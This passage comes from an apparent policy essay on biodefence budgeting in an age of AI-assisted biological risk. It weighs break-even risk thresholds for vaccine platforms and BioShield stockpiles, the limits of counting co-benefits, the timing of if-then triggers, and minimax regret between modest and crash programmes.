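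The War on the Rocks article, written by someone who works on AI in bioengineering, argues that this is also the right defence against AI. It says AI can help moderately skilled people modify existing viruses but can't yet invent entirely new ones, so the core of the defence is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. Policy has been uneven. BARDA says it needs billions more for influenza and for tools that work against many diseases, yet in 2025 HHS began winding down its mRNA projects.

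Even with platforms, COVID-19 vaccines arrived only after months of deaths. A factory that makes nothing between emergencies may also fail when it is needed, as the one in Baltimore did. Contracts should therefore pay for regular production of useful vaccines and for timed drills, with payment depending on the results. Volunteers in fast trials also need compensation arrangements in place before the trials start.

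Threat-specific stockpiles do worst on the tests. Their co-benefits are small, they expire, and AI makes it harder to guess which agent an attacker would choose. ASPR expects replacing 13 former BioShield products to cost $947 million in FY2029. For illustration, suppose the agents these products cover account for a fifth of the expected loss, and the products would prevent half of the harm from those agents. Then *r* is 10%, and the purchase breaks even at a yearly risk of about 0.95%, three times the median forecast.

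Some stockpiles, such as anthrax antibiotics, would still pass the break-even test. Exposed people need these drugs within days, too soon for any platform to help, and the drugs are cheap and have ordinary uses. A stockpile can also push attackers towards agents that are harder to make. The sensible reform is to repeat the break-even calculation each time a batch expires, instead of replacing the batch because the old determination still stands.

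### Where these methods can go wrong

Co-benefits can become an excuse for funding a weak programme, because almost any programme produces some meetings, training or scientific papers, and a department defending its budget will count them all. One safeguard is to value a co-benefit at no more than the cost of the cheapest other way to get it. By this rule, BioWatch gets almost no credit for the meetings in Seattle. In the original example, the $600 million co-benefit lowered the break-even risk from 0.5% to 0.2%. If the government could get the same benefit for $100 million by other means, *B* is only $100 million and the threshold is 0.45%.

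A more serious objection comes from another article in War on the Rocks, which argues that combining defences against natural disease and attack was right for its time, but that adversaries can now design threats to evade surveillance and defeat stockpiled drugs. If so, a system tuned to influenza would have a large *B* and a small *r*. This is a good reason to test defences against altered microbes, using computer simulations or harmless substitutes. The objection applies more to drugs and disease tests than to masks and ventilation, and so far it fits a capable state better than a novice with a chatbot.

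Rules that tie a measurable sign of danger to a response agreed beforehand can trigger that response too late. Experts at a 2025 workshop recommended these "if-then" rules, and *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants thought such rules could work even when nobody can quantify the overall risk. But RAND (2026), presenting a strategy of nine layered measures, warned that some safeguards take years to build and that waiting until the danger is undeniable would leave a gap.

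A trigger must therefore allow for the time the response takes. Suppose the crash programme is worthwhile above a yearly risk of 1.25%, takes two years to build, and the risk doubles every year. The government would then have to start when the risk reaches about 0.3%, which is already the median forecast. If the risk instead stays flat, starting at 0.3% would waste billions. Quick and slow measures therefore need different treatment. A company can tighten a filter in days, so it can wait for a test result. Factories, trained staff and verified screening software take years, so the government should begin the cheap early stages now and delay the expensive ones until the evidence changes.

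Triggers should loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. If trials with newer models keep finding that the models give novices little help in the laboratory, some access checks should lapse. Without such a rule, safeguards may stay in place after the evidence stops supporting them, as BioWatch has.

The hardest objection is that a robust choice may leave a country unprepared for the worst case. The modest programme came out best in the regret table only because the highest yearly risk in the table was 1.5%. If a risk of 5% is added, the modest programme's largest regret becomes $15 billion and minimax regret favours the crash programme, as it does whenever the highest risk is above about 2.6%. A larger loss has a similar effect. If an attack would cost $10 trillion, the modest programme breaks even at a yearly risk of 0.02%.

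No method removes this problem, because someone has to decide which disasters are plausible enough to include. Material threat assessments also went wrong here, because any plausible attack was treated as a reason to buy countermeasures. A government that takes the worst case seriously should still ask how much of the harm a given measure would prevent, and for large imagined losses there is often no good estimate. Such losses strengthen the case for measures that can be scaled up quickly, such as factories that can switch products and masks that anyone can wear, more than the case for 75 million doses against a single microbe.
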